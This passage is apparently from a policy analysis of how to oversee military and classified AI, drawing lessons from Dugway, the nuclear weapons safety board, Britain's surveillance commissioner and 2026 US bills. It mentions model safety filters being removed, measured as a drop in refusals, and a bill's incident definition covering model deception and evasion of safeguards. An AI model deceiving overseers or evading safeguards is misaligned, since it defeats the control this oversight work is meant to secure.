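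Secrecy explains little here, since Dugway was sending samples to commercial and university laboratories all over the country. An outside recipient discovered the problem, much as an outside researcher with a prototype card found the flaw in the Clipper chip. In the other cases, secrecy or the scope of the law mattered more:

| Case | Did a rule cover the work? | Was the work secret? | Main weakness |
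|---|---|---|---|
| Privately funded virus experiments | Only if they used listed organisms or toxins | Not necessarily | Legal scope, because the funding rules bind only those who take federal money |
| US projects reported in 2001 | Yes, though officials disagreed about what it allowed | Yes | Secrecy, because outsiders could not challenge the government's reading of the treaty |
| Soviet weapons programme | Yes, and the treaty banned the work | Yes | Secrecy combined with a lack of inspections |
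| Dugway | Yes, until staff declared the spores dead | No | Weak supervision, and a gap in scope that applied to every laboratory |

These cases cannot show whether military laboratories are less safe than civilian ones overall. That would require comparing accident rates for similar work, and military laboratories may do more of the riskiest work. Accidents in a secret laboratory may also never enter the statistics, so a low reported rate would not prove that the laboratory was safe.

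### Which lessons apply to AI?

The Dugway case suggests that repealing a security exemption would not by itself make classified AI safe. A law could require the Pentagon to test every adapted model and still achieve little if the tests were poor and commanders ignored the failures. A laboratory outside the Army discovered Dugway's error by examining a sample it had received. No outsider could examine a model on a classified network in the same way unless the government deliberately gave them access.

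California's AI law has a gap much like the one in the anthrax rules. Dugway's duties ended when its own staff declared the spores dead, and SB 53 largely lets a developer decide whether a changed model needs a new report. NIH had similar discretion over the Wuhan grant. In each case, the organisation that decides whether scrutiny is due has an interest in avoiding it, and no security exemption is involved.

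The 2001 projects raise a problem for any rule that depends on purpose. To defend a network against AI hackers, an agency might train a model to attack it. The model could attack someone else's network just as well, so outsiders would need to know how the agency stores and uses it, as well as why the agency says it trained it. The biological comparison is weaker on the law. No treaty bans military AI the way the convention bans germ weapons, so an agency with an offensive model would have less to hide than the Soviet Union did.

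The funding pause is a poor guide to whether AI developers would relocate. Virologists depended on the agency that imposed the pause, and they expected the pause to end. A five-year ban on federal life-science funding could close a university laboratory. Frontier developers pay for their own research, so a similar ban on AI grants would hardly affect them. They can also move a trained model far more easily than a virologist can move a laboratory.

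Anthrax is also easier to test than an AI model. A laboratory can find out whether spores are alive by trying to grow them, provided it checks enough of the sample. No comparable test exists for whether a model is safe, because that depends on what users ask it to do and which tools it can use. The military's testers therefore have a harder job than Dugway's did, and a failed safeguard could go unnoticed for longer.

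## How could the law spare security work without removing oversight?

A law can spare security work by exempting military uses of a model while keeping duties on the model itself. It can also replace public duties with secret ones, as long as someone outside the programme checks compliance. The best-documented precedent for outside checks is the US nuclear weapons complex, which regulated its own safety for more than 40 years until Congress created an independent board to oversee it.

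### Duties on the model, exemptions for uses

Under the simplest design, a developer's duties begin when it starts a training run. It has to assess the model, protect it from theft and report incidents, even if the only customer is an intelligence agency. The exemption frees the military from civilian rules about particular uses, such as choosing targets.

Under this design, the exemption would no longer relieve developers of real duties, so they would have little reason to move work. In the earlier example, the exemption saved a developer $50 million a year and changed its decision only if the model's civilian revenue fell within a range $50 million wide. If $45 million of that saving came from duties on the model, which would still apply under this design, the range would shrink to $5 million.

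California's SB 53 applies from the start of training, but a conflicting federal contract can override it. Legislators could close that gap by still requiring the developer to write a safety report and letting the contract change only who receives it. Congress would also need to cover federal agencies that train models themselves, much as the 2026 biology policy covers federal laboratories.

Adapted models need a different trigger for assessment, because retraining a model on an agency's files adds almost nothing to its total computation. The trigger could be a change in behaviour. Suppose a commercial model refuses 95 of 100 test requests for help with dangerous biology, and the agency's version refuses 40. A rule could require a new assessment whenever the number of refusals falls by more than ten, whether the developer retrained the model or just removed a filter. An outsider would have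 to choose the test requests, since a developer could pick ones that the change did not affect.

### Classified duties in place of public ones

Instead of exempting security work, a law could let a developer put its safety report in a secret annex, send incident reports to a body with security clearances, and keep unredacted records for later inspection. If these duties are as demanding as the public ones, moving work into a classified setting would not reduce the developer's regulatory burden. The duties would also improve oversight of classified work, which matters even if no work moves there.

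The proposed FRONTIER Act uses this design for secret deployments. SB 53 uses it only in part, because it does not require that any official receive the unredacted documents. A secret report is of little use unless the recipient has the time and skill to read it and can demand an answer.

Incident reports also need to cover events that have not hurt anyone. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition based on practice in nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biology, where operators report near misses. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Each claim would need evidence, such as tests showing that the model cannot help a non-specialist find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim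 would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could then investigate, with some access to the model's internal workings, and require every relevant developer to fix the problem.

Ortega limits the proposal to publicly deployed systems, so it would not cover a model that only the military uses. The method could still work for such a model, but with different claims. A military hacking model is supposed to find software flaws, so its safety case would have to rest on the claims that only authorised staff can use it and that nobody can copy its weights. A shared password would then count as an incident, even if no misuse followed.

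### How the nuclear weapons complex regulated itself

During the Second World War, the Army ran the Manhattan Project with no outside safety oversight. Scientists passed on what they knew about radiation, and contractors largely used their own judgement, according to the Library of Congress history *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the weapons complex to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and required it both to produce nuclear weapons and to regulate the safety of its own work. For the first 15 years, 70 per cent of the Commission's spending went on weapons.

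When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, it gave civilian nuclear power a separate regulator, but gave that regulator no authority over most of the weapons complex. The Energy Department took over the weapons plants and continued to oversee itself. This arrangement resembled an exemption by actor. It is evidence about what happens when a programme escapes outside oversight, but not about whether exemptions move work elsewhere, because the weapons work had always been in government.

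The safety record was poor. In December 1949, operators at Hanford in Washington state deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, compared with fewer than 30 in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The release was an experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium production, and people living downwind learned of it in 1986. Plutonium caught fire at Rocky Flats, near Denver, in 1957 and again in 1969. In October 1988 the public learned of a memo in which du Pont, the contractor at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, listed 30 significant reactor incidents over about three decades.

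Soil and groundwater contamination was widespread, and the complex was storing millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste. Offenhauer describes how the Cold War had made it seem legitimate to keep secrets and put production ahead of safety. That justification weakened as the arms race slowed in the late 1980s, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 made the public more worried about nuclear accidents. By the time the new board started work in 1989, the Energy Department had shut down all its major production facilities for safety reasons.

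### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Members of Congress mostly agreed that the complex needed outside oversight, but argued about how strong it should be. Many policymakers feared that a full regulator would cause enough delay and expense to amount to "unilateral disarmament". The compromise, enacted in September 1988, created a board of five technical experts with no power to enforce rules.

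The board can investigate, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and require reports from the Energy Department. Its main tool is the formal recommendation, which the energy secretary may reject but must answer. If the secretary accepts a recommendation, the secretary must produce a plan for carrying it out. DNFSB's *Board Enabling Legislation* also includes a procedure for imminent or severe threats, under which the president decides.

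Under the U.S. Code's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* provisions, the board cannot delay or prevent the construction of a facility, and it must consider whether its advice is technically and economically feasible. Its functions exclude the safety of atomic weapons, although it has access to information about them.

Responsibility for military AI could be divided as it is in the nuclear case, where the board's remit excludes weapons. A similar board could inspect how a developer trains, secures and tests a model, and leave the choice of targets to commanders. The division would be less clear than in the nuclear case, because training a model to choose targets better also changes the model the board is supposed to inspect.

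The board had considerable influence despite its weak powers. In its first 20 years, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation and drew up a plan to carry it out. Offenhauer credits the duty to respond and the members' expertise, but this history may favour the board because Offenhauer's office prepared it under an agreement with the board. The department also didn't always carry out accepted recommendations on time. In 1994 the board urged it to stabilise leftover plutonium and other dangerous materials, and in 2000 the board issued another recommendation because the work was behind schedule. The end of weapons production in 1992 had removed much of the pressure to compromise safety, so safety might have improved somewhat even without a board.

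Opponents have repeatedly tried to weaken the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). In 2017 its chairman proposed to the White House that the board be abolished. The next year, the Energy Department issued an order that restricted what its staff and contractors could tell the board and which facilities the board could oversee. Board members voted that same year to cut their staff by about a third, but Congress blocked the cut. In December 2019 Congress amended the law to strengthen the board's access to sites and information. DNFSB's *Our Mission and History* now expressly includes the safety of employees and contractors in the board's task, a responsibility the 2018 order had put in doubt.

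An inspector without enforcement powers needs a legislature willing to defend it. An AI oversight board would probably need its right to information written into law from the start. Otherwise the agency it oversees could cut off access by changing its procedures.

### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain gives its inspectors more direct control over secret work. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created a commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, to oversee surveillance by the intelligence agencies, armed forces and police. When an agency wants to intercept someone's communications, a minister and then a judge working with the commissioner must approve the warrant. In an emergency the agency can start with the minister's approval alone, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days. The commissioner's inspectors also visit the agencies and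 examine their records. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the commissioner's annual report but must lay the rest before Parliament.

The system's most serious known failure involved MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, which kept intercepted data on computers with inadequate controls over copying and deletion. A tribunal later found failings going back to 2014, but MI5 did not fully inform the commissioner until 2019. Inspectors with security clearances had missed the problem. But once the commissioner knew, he could send in inspectors, and his judges could refuse new warrants if MI5 did not fix its systems. America's nuclear board has no comparable power to withhold permission.

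For AI, this suggests requiring an independent judge or expert to approve the riskiest uses before they begin, or to review them quickly afterwards in emergencies. This would work best for separate decisions, such as whether an agency may train a model on citizens' travel records. Reviewers could not approve every prompt, and if they approved a whole model, they would learn little about how the agency planned to use it.

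### Time limits and reports to legislatures

A law could also make each exemption expire. An agency might get 12 months for a named use, then have to apply again and tell a legislative committee what had gone wrong. This would make moving work less attractive, because a developer that spent $100 million on a secure site to save $50 million a year would need two years to recover its money, and the exemption might last only one. It would also force the agency to review arrangements that might otherwise continue unnoticed.

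Legislatures usually renew security powers when they expire. Section 702 lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But the deadlines gave opponents a chance to win changes. Time limits are therefore more likely to produce information and amendments than to end a programme.

Congress has already adopted a modest reporting rule for military AI. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes a section of the 2026 defence act that requires the Pentagon to report waivers of its autonomous weapons directive, including the reason for each and how long it should last. Lawfare adds that the same section lets Congress see more of the department's legal analysis, and that another section requires the intelligence agencies to track the safety and fairness of their AI. LawAI, a legal research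 group, says the act also requires a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models. These rules improve oversight inside government but give the public no new right to see the results.

### The 2026 bills

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026, would create a category of "high-consequence" military AI that includes support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, and cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own networks. Before any such use, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically and completed a legal review, and that it could log the system's activity and shut it down. The defence committees would get 15 days' notice before deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours after it.

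Two features weaken the bill. The senior official would work for the defence secretary, who might want the system quickly. The notice also applies only to the first deployment of a *category* of application, so the Pentagon might be able to replace one company's targeting model with another's without telling Congress again. The bill's definition of an incident is more ambitious, because it covers a model's abilities as well as its uses. It includes previously undisclosed signs of deception, evasion of safeguards or automated research towards more powerful AI.

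Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require weapon systems to keep records of how they selected targets. It covers systems that only recommend or rank targets, which readers of the Pentagon's current directive could easily think are exempt from review. Pentagon staff with clearances would have to be able to audit them. But the bill applies to weapon systems, so the Pentagon could argue that it doesn't cover a general chatbot used at a headquarters.

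Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a newer proposal, a bill from Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks that would place reporting duties on AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million. They would report national security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of deciding that it was material. Every 90 days they would certify that their information was still accurate and complete. Which contractors the bill covers would depend on how the Pentagon measures a deal's value, because the 2025 agreements have ceilings above $100 million but recorded commitments far below it.

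The annual defence bill is more likely to become law than any of these. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate committee's version would require human supervision of AI weapons, records of target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. That version would give the Pentagon's testing office more work in a year when the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would have the department extend its weapons directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

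The House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and House Republicans planned to attach a disputed voter identification law, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before, also because of the war, in a vote of 50 to 46. In September, the government watchdog POGO (2026) expected the two chambers to negotiate a final text. The bill was still unfinished on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to add stronger AI rules.

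### Rules for every developer, or only for suppliers?

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to make developers protect their models from theft, misuse and sabotage. It draws on seven systems of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sets out three approaches with enforceable standards and a fourth that relies mainly on self-regulation.

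Under the strictest model, Congress would impose standards on every developer of high-risk AI. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations if necessary. A second model would apply only to companies that want to sell AI to federal agencies, and outside assessors would check their security. The third would be voluntary and run by an industry group. Mitch and colleagues rate the first model best for security but most burdensome for industry.

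Setting standards only for federal suppliers would make government work more regulated than civilian work, the opposite of a security exemption's effect, so a developer could avoid the rules by not selling to the government. Mitch and colleagues expect that possibility to keep the standards fairly loose, because strict ones would deter companies. Standards for every developer avoid this problem, since a company gains nothing by changing customers.

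The proposals also differ in who would receive the information:

| Proposal | What brings a developer or system under it | Who checks or receives reports | Independent of the military customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand's June bill | A high-risk military use | A senior Pentagon official, then the defence committees | Committees only |
| Schiff's bill | A weapon system that uses AI to recommend or engage targets | Pentagon staff with clearances | No |
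| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more | The Pentagon | No |
| Ortega's incident regime | Public release of a frontier model | A government agency | Depends on the agency |
| Mitch and colleagues' rules for all developers | A high-risk model, whoever buys it | An institute in the Commerce Department | Yes, though in the same administration |

None of the three bills in the table would create a body like the nuclear safety board. They would mostly give the Pentagon better information about its suppliers. That is useful, but it would do less to reveal the Pentagon's own mistakes.

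### Delay, leaks and scarce experts

Defence officials argue that AI must help American forces decide faster than their opponents, as Vincent reports. A long review could leave troops with an outdated model. Legislators can reduce that risk with short deadlines and an emergency route, like the 48-hour notice in Gillibrand's bill. Officials could start using the emergency route routinely, so the law should also require a report each time they use it. Skipping oversight can also cause delay. The nuclear weapons complex put production first for decades, and all its major production facilities ended up closed.

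Officials can also object that every additional reader of a secret could leak it, and that a central file of models' weaknesses would attract spies. A law can limit these risks by having inspectors read sensitive material on site and leave the working details of an attack out of their reports. The US nuclear board and Britain's commissioner show that people outside a programme can handle its secrets. The developer's engineers already know about a model's weaknesses, so a small team of inspectors may add only slightly to the danger.

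The shortage of experts is harder to solve. An inspector has to understand frontier models, pass a long background check and turn down a much larger salary from a developer. Paying 50 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, about 0.002 per cent of a $1.15 trillion defence budget, so finding the people is harder than paying them. Most people with the right skills have worked for the companies they would inspect, or hope to. A government could start background checks before it needs the staff and bar inspectors from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave. A small body could also inspect a sample of models instead of all, since only a few companies train frontier models.

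### The case against blanket exemptions

Many civil society groups object to exempting security work. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, ECNL, a European civic freedoms group, argued in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* that nobody can define in advance a technology that serves only national security, because a developer will not build one system for investigating a drug gang and another for a bomb threat. ECNL also thought the Act's basic requirements for accuracy and security were most needed where errors could do most harm. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several other groups endorsed the paper.

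ECNL proposed that any exemption for national security should pass a test of strict necessity and proportionality. It would have kept a military exemption but limited it to defined operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Its position was stronger two years later, when it reported in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) that it and the campaign Stop Killer Robots had jointly opposed blanket exemptions for military AI as well and called for risk assessments before and throughout a system's use.

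A necessity test is hard to apply in practice because a developer selling a surveillance tool cannot know whether a future use will be necessary. The test works better if ordinary duties apply by default and the agency using the tool has to request an exemption for a specific use. An independent body could then ask why the agency cannot meet a particular duty. For example, an agency might have a good reason to keep secret where it uses a face-recognition system, but no good reason to skip testing the system's error rate.

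These groups might also object that classified duties would make secret programmes look accountable while the public still could not judge them. The MI5 case supports that concern, since even a strong overseer can miss what an agency does not disclose. Publishing whatever does not reveal an operation would partly address this. An oversight body could report how many models it inspected, how many exemptions it granted and refused, and how often an agency ignored its advice. These figures would not let outsiders check a particular model, but they would show whether the body had approved every request.
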